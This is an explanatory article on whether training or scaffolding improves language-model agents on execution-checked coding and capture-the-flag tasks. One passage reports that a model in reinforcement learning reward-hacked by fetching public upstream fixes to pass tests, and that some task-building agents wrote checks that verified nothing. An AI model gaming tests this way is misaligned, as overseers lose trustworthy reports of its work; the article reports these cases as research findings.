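# Training versus Scaffolding for Language-Model Agents on Execution-Based Tasks

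## Model, scaffold, environment and verifier

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay the same while the model is in use. The software around the model, called the scaffold, writes the prompts, offers the tools, runs the commands and records what has happened so far. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further, which changes the weights. They can also leave the weights alone and improve the scaffold, or give the agent more time and attempts.

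Much of the evidence on training and scaffolding comes from tasks where running a program shows whether the agent succeeded, such as repairing software or solving security exercises. How much each contributes also affects who can produce new offensive security capabilities. Anyone with access to a model can write a new scaffold for it, but training it requires either an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, or the developer's cooperation.

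Many authors write "harness" for scaffold, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent. A stateless model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it all the relevant history each time.

### Repairing one bug

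Suppose an agent has to fix a reported bug in the equation solver of a Python mathematics library. The scaffold builds a prompt from the bug report, some instructions and a description of the available commands. The model returns brief reasoning and one command, such as a search for the relevant function. The scaffold runs the command in the environment. This is usually a container, an isolated computer system with its own copy of the code, which the operator can discard and restore to its starting state. The environment returns the command's output, which the scaffold adds to the prompt before calling the model again.

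*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows one step from the middle of such a repair. The open file has 3,093 lines, and the scaffold displays a small numbered window of them. The model writes that the code needs to check that all powers are the same, then issues a command to replace lines 404 to 407. A syntax checker inspects the edit. If the edit is malformed, the scaffold discards it and prompts the model for another. Otherwise, the window displays the changed lines and the next round begins.

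Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop continues until the model stops requesting commands and writes a closing message, which can take hundreds of commands. Each command lengthens the prompt, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) it can process in a single call. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. A spending limit can also end the loop. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per bug report, after which their system submitted whatever edits existed.

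The verifier then checks whether the attempt succeeded. For a bug repair, the verifier is a test suite. At least one test that failed because of the bug must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. The model's closing message does not affect the result. Anthropic likewise separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A travel agent may report a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

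Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop as three operations at each time step *t*:

```
r_t, a_t  = Act(m_t)
s_t, o_t  = Execute(s_{t-1}, a_t)
m_{t+1}   = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t)
```

The model produces a response *r* from the memory *m*, and the response contains an action *a*. The action moves the environment to a new state *s* and yields an observation *o*. The scaffold then revises the memory. In their own agent, the memory held the initial prompt and the last three responses and observations. Keeping the last ten instead would change almost every later prompt without changing the model's weights. The full sequence of responses, actions and observations is the trajectory of the attempt.

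### Tasks that a machine can check

An execution-based task has an instruction, an environment in a known starting state, and a verifier that a computer can run. Plenty of useful work has no such verifier. Anthropic gives the example of research, where experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive.

A mechanical check is useful for both training and scaffolding. In training, its result can be used to select attempts for a model to imitate, or serve directly as a reward. In use, the operator can rely on it to choose which of many attempts to keep. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, saw the potential for training in security exercises, which a model can attempt repeatedly with success as the signal for improvement. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, stress choosing among attempts in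 use, and add that this requires an environment that can be reset. An agent can keep retrying on new copies of a local file, but not on a live service that locks an account after several failed logins.

Five test beds come up repeatedly. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python repositories (stores of a project's code and its history). It started with about 90,000 code changes and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human fix and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing functions still work. The average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average human fix edits about 33, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

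Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, including compiling code, configuring systems and training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as 89 hand-crafted tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution.

The other three test beds consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. The verifier only has to compare the submitted string with the flag.

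- InterCode-CTF, which *InterCode* (2023) introduced, has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level.
- NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from New York University's annual CSAW competition and stands at university level.
- Cybench has 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest and 24 hours 54 minutes for the hardest.

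Scores on such sets become outdated quickly. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a later version, rose from 40% to over 80% within a year. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTF challenges may be approaching saturation, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports the same of static security tests in general. Terminal-Bench now drops any task that every model in the latest generation solves five times out of five. Benchmark tasks also often differ from what developers do at a terminal, according to *TerminalWorld* (2026). An old set can still be used to compare two versions of one agent, provided that neither version scores near the maximum.

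### What a higher score can come from

An agent's results can improve because of new weights, a new scaffold, or a larger inference budget (the tokens, turns, attempts or money it may use on a task). Early experiments include a clear example of each.

Jimenez and colleagues changed the weights of CodeLlama, an open model, by training it on real fixes. Before this training, it typically returned placeholder text or unrelated code when asked for a repair. Afterward it resolved 0.70% of SWE-bench, more than ChatGPT-3.5 and less than Claude 2. Yang and colleagues kept the model, GPT-4 Turbo, fixed and changed the scaffold. On a subset of 300 tasks, the agent solved 11% through a plain Linux shell and 18% through commands designed for a language model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of samples per problem. Codex, an early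 OpenAI coding model that shares its name with the later agent, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. These are historical results from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three approaches.

Wei and colleagues list five ways someone could improve a security agent without outside help, and sort them by when the computation takes place. They say that computation before the agent is used generally builds abilities that transfer to other challenges, while computation during use helps with the current challenge.

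| Method | What it changes | When the computation takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Inference budget | During use |
| More rounds per attempt | Inference budget | During use |
| Prompt refinement after failures | Scaffold | During use |
| Workflow refinement | Scaffold | Before use |
| Self-training on successful attempts | Weights | Before use |

These categories overlap. A scaffold can produce training data: the agent makes many attempts, the verifier selects the successful ones, and the model learns to imitate them. This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Self-training in the table works this way, and it moves part of what the scaffold achieved into the weights. A model can also train inside a scaffold. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier checks the model's own attempts, and the result is the reward. The model makes those attempts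 with one particular set of tools, and its weights may adapt to them. Scaffolds are also adapted to models. Bolin notes that Codex CLI comes with separate instructions for specific models.

Fu and colleagues point out that code an agent writes for its own use during a task, such as a temporary tool or an extra test, is a further complication because it works like part of the scaffold but was written by the model.

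Some benchmarks also include training data. SWE-bench came with a training set of 19,000 issues and their fixes from 37 repositories outside the test set. Jimenez and colleagues did not require these fixes to include tests. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages, has 1,632 test tasks and 4,723 validated tasks for reinforcement learning.

All this makes it hard to attribute a score to one component. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a fuller terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard scaffold and GPT-4o did worse, so the scaffold's effect depended on the model.

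The published results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder release with 74 tasks, therefore list pairs of model and scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 33.8%. These entries differ in both model and scaffold, and the gap between them is less than one task. Entries that share a scaffold are easier to interpret. The other models run in Claude Code scored lower than Fable 5, with 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 14.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.1% for GLM 5.2. The model clearly matters a great deal here, although Claude Code may suit Anthropic's own models best. In their survey of the field, *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran matched comparisons and also found limits to what can be attributed to a single component. They ask developers to report the system and runtime conditions along with the score.

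The budget is one of those conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the strongest models can do.

### Counting attempts

Because a model's output varies from run to run, an agent may fail a task once and solve it the next time. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds; pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making *n* attempts at a task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counting the *c* successes:

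pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* that all failed. The fraction C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains no success. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25. There are 495 ways to choose four of the 12 attempts, and 126 of these contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75.

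Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. For any *k* above 1, the estimate is too low on average because the formula is curved, so chance errors in the observed rate do not cancel out. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.68.

A benchmark reports the average over its tasks, so two agents with the same pass@1 can gain different amounts from extra attempts. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts at every task, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@4 is about 0.75. If it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@1 and pass@4 are both 0.25.

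The measure also assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt, which Chen and colleagues call an oracle. In their tests, a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests chose among them, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability. In capture-the-flag tasks, a correct flag is usually easy to recognise, but a programmer with a new bug may have no test that identifies the right repair. For users who need consistency, Anthropic suggests a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds in three consecutive attempts only about 42% of the time.

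### Where the two views part

The case for training and the case for scaffolding make different predictions on four questions.

1. Do scaffold gains last as models improve? One can run an elaborate scaffold and a plain command loop on successive generations of models with the same budget. If the gap between them closes, the scaffold was making up for weaknesses that later training removed.

2. Do trained gains carry over? The test is to take a model that trained in one scaffold on one family of tasks, move it to a different scaffold and to unfamiliar tasks, and compare it there with the same model before training. A gain that disappears after the move was largely a fit to the training set-up.

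3. What do training and repeated attempts buy for the same compute? A fair comparison sets the trained model's pass@1 against the untrained model's pass@k, with *k* large enough to use up the cost of training spread over the tasks that the model will face. It also matters whether the untrained model catches up at large *k*, since training would then have made existing solutions more frequent without adding many new ones.

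4. Must execution verify the training data? Researchers can train copies of one model on equal numbers of trajectories of different kinds: successes that a verifier confirmed in a real environment, unfiltered attempts from the same environment, and simulated trajectories, in which a language model invented the environment's output. If all the copies then do equally well on new tasks in real environments, the expense of running and checking every training example was unnecessary.

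## The case for training in executable environments

A scaffold can show a model an error message, but the model still has to read it, work out what went wrong and try something different. Advocates of training hold that strong models already do this and weaker ones often don't, so scaffolds mainly help strong models. In their view, a weaker model needs to make many attempts in real environments, have each result checked, and be trained on the attempts that worked. It then learns to read errors, recover from them and persist with long tasks. These habits are stored in the weights, so anyone who later runs the model gets them without extra work.

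*Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026), a company report on its own agent model, argues that coordinating a model at run time cannot by itself create reliable file handling, code execution or control over long tasks. It also argues that training on answers detached from an executable environment cannot produce a model that works reliably in one, because the environment determines which failures the model encounters and how to tell when the work is finished. The team also built an elaborate scaffold and uses it to collect training data, so it claims only that a scaffold is not enough.

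Results on the first version of Terminal-Bench fit this view. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several open-weight models in one scaffold, Terminus-2. Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 37.5% of the tasks, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model with 32 billion parameters, solved 5.0%. Extra attempts hardly helped the 7B model from the older family, even at 16 per task. Wu, Li and colleagues then trained the 32B model on 50,733 trajectories that had passed a verifier, and it solved 35.3% in the same scaffold, though its low starting score left a lot of room for improvement. They chose the older family because it predates Terminal-Bench, so the models were unlikely to have seen the test tasks.

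### Imitating the attempts that pass

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simpler of the two main training methods. In the equation solver example, a model, often a stronger one called the teacher, attempts to repair the bug 12 times, each time in a fresh copy of the container. The test suite passes after five of the attempts. The developers discard the other seven, keep at most two of the five successes, and train a model called the student to imitate them. In self-training, the student is the same model that made the attempts.

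Imitation works one token at a time. At each point in a saved trajectory, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that the record contains. The quantity to minimise is

loss = − Σ log p(y_t | everything before y_t)

where the sum usually runs only over the tokens that the model wrote. The environment's outputs serve as context: the student learns what to do after a given error message, not how to produce one.

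The cap on examples per task matters because easy tasks produce more successes. Suppose a training set has 100 easy bugs, which the agent repairs in all 12 attempts, and 100 hard ones, each of which it repairs only once. Without a cap, the easy bugs supply 1,200 of the 1,300 successful trajectories. With a cap of two per bug, they supply 200 of 300.

Successful trajectories often contain mistakes, which are useful because a student can learn to recover from errors only if its training data contains some. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes keeping faulty steps in the trajectory but excluding them from the loss, so that the student learns to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

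Much of the effort of collecting training trajectories goes into attempts that nobody uses. Wu, Li and colleagues generated about 1.03 million tasks to obtain 50,733 verified trajectories, a yield of 4.9%.

### Rewarding the model's own attempts

Imitation learning makes no use of the information in failed attempts, and its examples stay the same while the model improves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes new attempts throughout training, and both successes and failures change its weights.

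The version that the GLM-5 Team uses for reasoning tasks builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, the verifier gives each attempt a reward R, and the training software computes an advantage A for each one:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

An attempt's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than the model's other attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries to repair a bug eight times and two attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the group mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing attempts and lowers the probability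 of those in the six failed attempts. To keep the process stable, training limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If one of eight attempts passed, it would receive +2.65, but if seven passed, each would receive +0.38. For agent tasks, the GLM-5 Team subtracts the mean but skips the division, so if a quarter of the attempts passed, each pass would receive +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

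If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Useful tasks are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2026) estimated the pass rate on every training task and removed those that were too easy, along with noisy failures. A set of environments can also become less useful as the model improves, which is one reason developers want so many.

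The verdict covers a whole attempt, which may contain a hundred commands, so good and bad steps in the same attempt receive the same advantage. The Qwen Team added penalties for exceeding the turn limit and for badly formed tool calls, and applied the second penalty only to the tokens in the faulty call. Environments also add noise, because a container crash looks like a failed repair. The GLM-5 Team excluded such attempts and replaced them with copies of valid ones, or dropped the group if too few valid attempts remained.

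During this kind of training, the software-engineering version of Qwen3-Coder-Next increased its average from 50 to 130 turns per attempt. The Qwen Team interprets this as an emerging ability to handle long tasks. The increase fits the claim that training produces persistence, but taking more than twice as many turns also uses more of the inference budget, which may account for part of the model's gain.

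The model also learned to reward hack, passing the tests by copying the real fix for a bug instead of working out its own. The repositories in the training tasks are public, so these fixes exist online. The team had removed the obvious traces of them from the containers, but as the model grew more capable, it found other ways to download the project's later history. The team couldn't disconnect the containers from the internet, since legitimate repairs may require installing packages or reading documentation. Instead, it blocked commands that combined a link to the repository with a download tool, told the agent why, and then inspected trajectories by hand. It reports that the blocker effectively eliminated the behaviour.

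### From old bugs to hundreds of thousands of tasks

Both methods need tasks that come with a working environment and a verifier. SWE-Gym supplied such tasks in 2024. According to *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SWE-Gym rolls a repository back to just before a real bug fix, uses the original bug report as the task, and uses the tests that came with the fix as the verifier. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits SWE-Gym as the first open training environment for software-engineering agents and calls its gains on SWE-bench notable.

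SWE-smith (2025) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a repository whose tests passed and inserting a bug that made some of them fail. A few repositories can then yield many tasks. But as Wu, Zhang and colleagues note, every task is a repair, and the variety of tasks depends on the repositories and the kinds of bugs one can insert.

By 2026, model developers were using both approaches at a much larger scale. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team mined code changes on GitHub. For each bug, an agent built a container and wrote a script that had to distinguish the broken version from the fixed one. Some of these agents took shortcuts too and wrote scripts that checked nothing meaningful, so the team added a way to detect such scripts automatically. The team also inserted bugs into existing collections, including SWE-smith's. It kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and they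 passed again once it was removed, and it generated a matching bug report for each. This produced about 800,000 verifiable tasks. A larger model from the same family then served as the teacher, working in several scaffolds.

The finished model has 80 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored between 70.6% and 71.3% with three scaffolds. DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, scored between 67.2% and 72.6% with the same scaffolds. The Qwen Team concludes that more agent training, and not just a bigger model, makes coding agents more capable.

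That conclusion is plausible, but the scores don't isolate the effect of the 800,000 tasks. The model also trained on trillions of tokens of code and text, and the report's main text doesn't compare it with a copy trained without the tasks. The closest evidence comes from an intermediate training stage. As the team increased the amount of training data in that stage, scores on SWE-bench tasks rose steadily when the test used the scaffold that had produced the trajectories, and much less when it used another.

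GLM-5's results are even harder to interpret. Its developers turned real bug reports and code changes into more than 10,000 environments across nine programming languages, and added several thousand terminal tasks. Between GLM-4.7, its predecessor, and GLM-5, scores rose from 73.8% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 41.0% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Terminus-2, and from 23.5% to 43.2% on CyberGym, a test built on real software vulnerabilities. However, the GLM-5 Team also scaled the model up to 744 billion parameters, about twice the size of GLM-4.5, changed its architecture, and revised the training data and the reinforcement-learning method, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the environments.

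Terminal-Universe is more informative, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues took one finished model, Qwen3.5-27B, and varied only the data for further training. They started from the premise that recorded agent trajectories were plentiful while environments remained scarce. A trajectory is a fixed record of one attempt, whereas an environment lets a stronger model retry the task, lets developers check the result, and can host new tasks.

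They therefore rebuilt environments from the records. Software replayed the file operations in a trajectory to restore each file to its state before the agent changed it. For terminal tasks, only 40% of the resulting workspaces were complete enough for their task. An agent then raised the share to 94% by supplying the missing files without solving the task. The process yielded about 37,300 usable environments. Other agents invented tasks in them and wrote tests, and Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, provided the solutions.

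The scores below are for Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus-2.

| Training data added to Qwen3.5-27B | Trajectories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% |
| Original recorded trajectories | 35,800 | 40.3% |
| Same tasks, solved again by the teacher | 35,800 | 52.9% |
| New tasks within one project, all attempts | 35,100 | 56.0% |
| New tasks within one project, passing attempts only | 25,400 | 56.4% |
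| New tasks across two projects, all attempts | 7,100 | 53.2% |
| New tasks across two projects, passing attempts only | 3,500 | 55.4% |
| Full mixture, including sessions with follow-up requests | 32,000 | 58.1% |

The model and the scaffold stay the same from row to row, so the 11.9-point rise from the first row to the last is due to training. The rise was 10.4 points in Claude Code. Smaller differences in the table are less certain because scores typically varied by two to four points between runs. Training on 3,500 passing attempts at longer, harder tasks that span two projects raised the score almost as much as training on 25,400 at simpler tasks.

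New environments also seemed more valuable than more data from old ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues started with 17,558 environments, each with one task and one solution, and compared three ways of doubling the data. Adding environments raised the score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second task to each environment raised it to 53.8% and adding a second solution to each task raised it to 53.9%. The variation between runs is large enough that these differences are suggestive at best, but Wu, Li and colleagues found something similar. They trained on 10,000 trajectories, including 1,000 from each of eight specialised domains, and leaving out any one domain lowered the score, by up to 9.7 points.

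There is also some direct evidence on recovery. The full mixture contains about 3,100 sessions in which a simulated user keeps adding requests, and in 70% of them the agent fails and later repairs the fault. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested the trained model on EvoCode-Bench v2, where each task is a series of requests and a run earns credit only up to its first failure. The score, which counts a request if any of four runs reaches and passes it, rose from 6.3% to 20.1%. Training on single-request tasks alone had already raised it to 18.4%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the sessions with follow-up requests.

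### CTF-Dojo

Zhuo and colleagues applied this approach to security. They argue that specialised scaffolds had produced strong results on capture-the-flag challenges with proprietary models, but fell short with open-weight models because those models had no suitable training data. The same group had already tried simulated trajectories in Cyber-Zero. For CTF-Dojo, they wanted execution-verified trajectories, which come from a real environment and end with the correct flag.

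They assembled 658 challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, after removing any that overlapped with the test sets. An automated pipeline packaged the challenges in containers, and 650 of them worked in all three separate checks. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, served as teachers. Together they solved 274 challenges at least once, producing 1,006 successful trajectories. Removing duplicates and keeping at most two per challenge reduced these to 486.

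The students were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues tested each before and after training in the same scaffold, with the same limit on turns, and averaged three attempts per task. They had to leave out a few test challenges that they could not set up, which left 323. The results for the 32B model were as follows, with the gain converted into tasks:

| Test set | Tasks | Before | After | Additional tasks solved |
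|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 16 |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 11 |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 5 |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 32 |

Half of the additional tasks are at high-school level, where the model already solved about two-thirds before training. On Cybench, the score more than tripled, but only from two tasks to seven. The trained model still fails about nine in ten of the university-level challenges. The two smaller student models each gained about 18 tasks. These gains are modest, but the training set was very small, at 486 examples, and given the study's design, little besides the training could explain them.

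The scores rose almost linearly as the number of trajectories grew from zero to 486, by about two points per hundred trajectories for the 32B model. The one exception was the 14B model, which scored slightly lower with 100 trajectories (19.8%) than with none (20.1%). The gains hadn't leveled off by 486 trajectories, so more data of the same kind would probably have helped, but this is no basis for predicting the effect of several thousand. Collecting more was difficult because the teachers had solved many of the challenges only once in 12 attempts.

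Zhuo and colleagues raised the yield by giving the teacher hints, which would normally count as scaffolding. For 150 of the 658 challenges, they found write-ups in which competition participants explained their solutions. They removed the flags and put the text in the teacher's prompt. Across six models, the average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217. For the two teachers, it rose from about 200 to 223 and from about 157 to 214. The researchers then deleted the hints from the saved trajectories and checked a fifth of the trajectories by hand for traces of them. The student therefore trained on trajectories in which the agent appears to solve the challenge unaided, and the researchers tested it without hints. Some of the benefit of the inference-time help could thus pass into the student's weights.

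Varying incidental details of the environment between attempts had a similar effect. Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges within four attempts with variation and 169 without. Part of the gain may be luck, since a new configuration can avoid a fault that made the previous one unsolvable.

Zhuo and colleagues call the write-ups crucial for training, but they compare the number of challenges solved during collection, not the performance of students trained with and without hinted trajectories. The extra successes presumably helped, given the slope of the scaling curve, though they could be less typical of how an agent has to work without hints.

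### How much comes from the teacher

One objection is that much of this is distillation, in which a weaker model learns to copy a stronger model's solutions. On that reading, the environments only serve to record those solutions, and training spreads existing ability to smaller models without creating new ability.

Several of the results support the objection. The 32B student that Wu, Li and colleagues trained scored 35.3% on the first Terminal-Bench, just below its teacher's 37.5%. The Terminal-Universe student reached 58.1%, and its teacher scores 74.5%. The comparison between recorded and repeated solutions is stronger evidence, because the two training sets covered the same number of tasks from the same sources and neither went through a verifier. Replacing the original agents' solutions with a strong teacher's raised the score from 40.3%, below the untrained model's, to 52.9%. Among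 the new tasks within one project, discarding the attempts that failed the tests made almost no difference. In Terminal-Universe, then, the quality of the teacher accounts for much more of the gain than checking its solutions does.

CTF-Dojo doesn't fit this pattern as well, because its 32B student outscored both teachers. The student solved 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 30.3% for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 24.5% for Qwen3-Coder. Zhuo and colleagues also trained students on one teacher's trajectories at a time, and each outscored its teacher. The student trained only on Qwen3-Coder's trajectories solved 29.4%, about 16 more tasks than Qwen3-Coder, and the one trained only on DeepSeek's solved 31.3%, about three more than DeepSeek.

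A student can overtake its teacher in this way because it trains on better work than the teacher would typically produce in a test. The verifier has removed the failures, and some of the successes came from hints that the teacher won't have in a test. The student also starts with knowledge of its own. Any gain from the verifier's filtering comes from execution, while any gain from the hints comes from the people who wrote them, and the published comparisons don't separate the two. The student also isn't better on every benchmark. It solved seven Cybench tasks to DeepSeek's 11, and its overall lead comes mainly from the university-level set.

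Simple copying also doesn't explain a result from Wu, Li and colleagues, whose 32B student solved 63% of the tasks with 16 attempts per task, more than its teacher solved with the same number.

A gain without a teacher would best answer the objection. Self-training could show this, as could reinforcement learning that starts from a model not trained on a teacher's demonstrations. The large releases of 2026 don't provide such a test. Qwen3-Coder-Next learned from its own attempts, and the ways it found to reach the published fixes were new to its developers, which suggests that it did more than replay demonstrations. But it had already trained on a teacher's trajectories, and its final scores combine the effects of both stages.

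## The case for better scaffolds

Developers who concentrate on scaffolds point out that the same model can produce very different results in different scaffolds. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists ten agents that ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores ranged from 58.0% with Claude Code to 81.8% with the ForgeCode scaffold, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the ForgeCode result from its published code. The next-highest agent scored 76.4%, solving about 16 more tasks than Claude Code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scores ranged from 13.9% to 37.6%.

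Lee and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often matters as much as the model. But in their results, Haiku in its best scaffold scored 20 points below Opus in its worst.

Scaffolds also have practical advantages. A scaffold is ordinary code, so developers can read it, change it and test it within a day. They can do this even with models that only the laboratory can train. The same scaffold may also work with the next model.

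Commercial developers put a lot of work into scaffolds. *HARBOR* (2026) cites an audit of Claude Code which estimated that 98.4% of its codebase handles permissions, context, tools and recovery from failures, leaving 1.6% for the logic of the AI's decisions. The audit measured the amount of code, but not how much each part adds to the agent's success.

### Tools, context, memory and checks

Each part of a scaffold addresses a particular way that agents fail. For example, if an agent repairing an equation solver can only edit by overwriting whole files, it must reproduce 3,000 lines to change four, and a mistake anywhere else creates a new bug. Tools designed for the model, such as SWE-agent's line-by-line editor, avoid this problem.

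*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives more recent measurements, from agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. It lists the edits behind its best agents and the change in SWE-bench Verified score after each. Adding a tool that extracts snippets of code raised the score by 10 points, and three successive revisions of the editing tools raised it by 1, 5 and 2 points. These edits come from the most successful lines of development, so luck has probably inflated the gains.

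The largest step in that record, 22 points, followed a change to the agent's testing logic. The scaffold can make the agent run tests before it submits, and return any failures to the model to correct. This guards against an agent that fixes the reported equation, breaks a different one and declares the job finished.

A scaffold can also manage the context window. During a long repair, search results and test logs fill the window, which can push out the bug report or make the relevant error message hard to find. Codex uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary, but the summary can omit what the agent later needs.

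Lee and colleagues measured this loss in an agent that wrote scaffolds for a text-classification task. When the agent saw the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, its median scaffold classified 34.6% of examples correctly. Adding model-written summaries raised the median only to 34.9%. When the agent could instead search the full records of earlier runs, which the agent's own scaffold kept in files outside the context window, the median was 50.0%.

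More context isn't necessarily better either. On the same kind of task, the scaffold Lee and colleagues finally selected scored 48.6% and added about 11,400 tokens of context, while ACE, a hand-designed scaffold, scored 40.9% and added about 50,800. Classification is very different from software repair, so the effect may not be the same size there.

Memory keeps information that would otherwise be lost when a task ends or the context window fills up. The scaffold stores notes, such as the cause of an earlier failure, and returns them to the model when they seem relevant. Without these notes, the agent may repeat a mistake it has already diagnosed.

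*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory by adding it to a scaffold that had only a shell. The bare scaffold solved 51.7% of the 30 hard tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. With long-term memory alone added, it solved more than the Codex scaffold's 56.7%, a gain of at least one or two tasks over the bare scaffold. An automated process had built the memory from attempts at the same benchmark, so some of the notes may have been useful only for those tasks.

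Planning is meant to keep an agent from editing code before it has found the cause of a bug, or from losing track of the remaining work. The survey by Fu and colleagues describes scaffolds that have the model divide the task into ordered steps, build the plan around the structure of the code, search among alternative courses of action, or follow a fixed workflow.

The evidence for planning is thinner because planning is hard to separate from the rest of an agent's behaviour. Written advice about strategy, which is one way to encourage planning, did poorly in tests by Lin and colleagues. When they used ACE to compile a playbook of strategies from earlier attempts and placed it in the model's context, the score was 68.9%, compared with 69.7% without it. Putting the system prompt from their own improved scaffold into the bare one also lowered the score. New tools, memory and middleware (code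 that intervenes between the model's calls, for instance to enforce a rule) each raised it.

Finally, a scaffold can call other models. A model that reviews its own repair may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake, whereas a second model, or a new session with the same one, starts without that reasoning. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that arrived at this arrangement by itself. The system's best agent makes several repairs and has another model choose among them. That agent solved 50.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, while its ancestor solved 20.0%. But it also had better tools, and making several repairs uses more of the inference budget, so the 30-point gain is an upper limit on what the second model contributed.

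Lin and colleagues found that combining scaffold components that each helped on their own gave less than the sum of their separate gains. On the hard tasks, their full scaffold scored 53.3%, below the version with memory alone. They attribute this to interference between components on long tasks.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most comparisons of scaffolds involve one or two models, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs many models on a range of benchmarks, usually in more than one scaffold, and publishes both accuracy and cost. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses its results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The benchmarks include software repair, scientific programming, web browsing and customer service.

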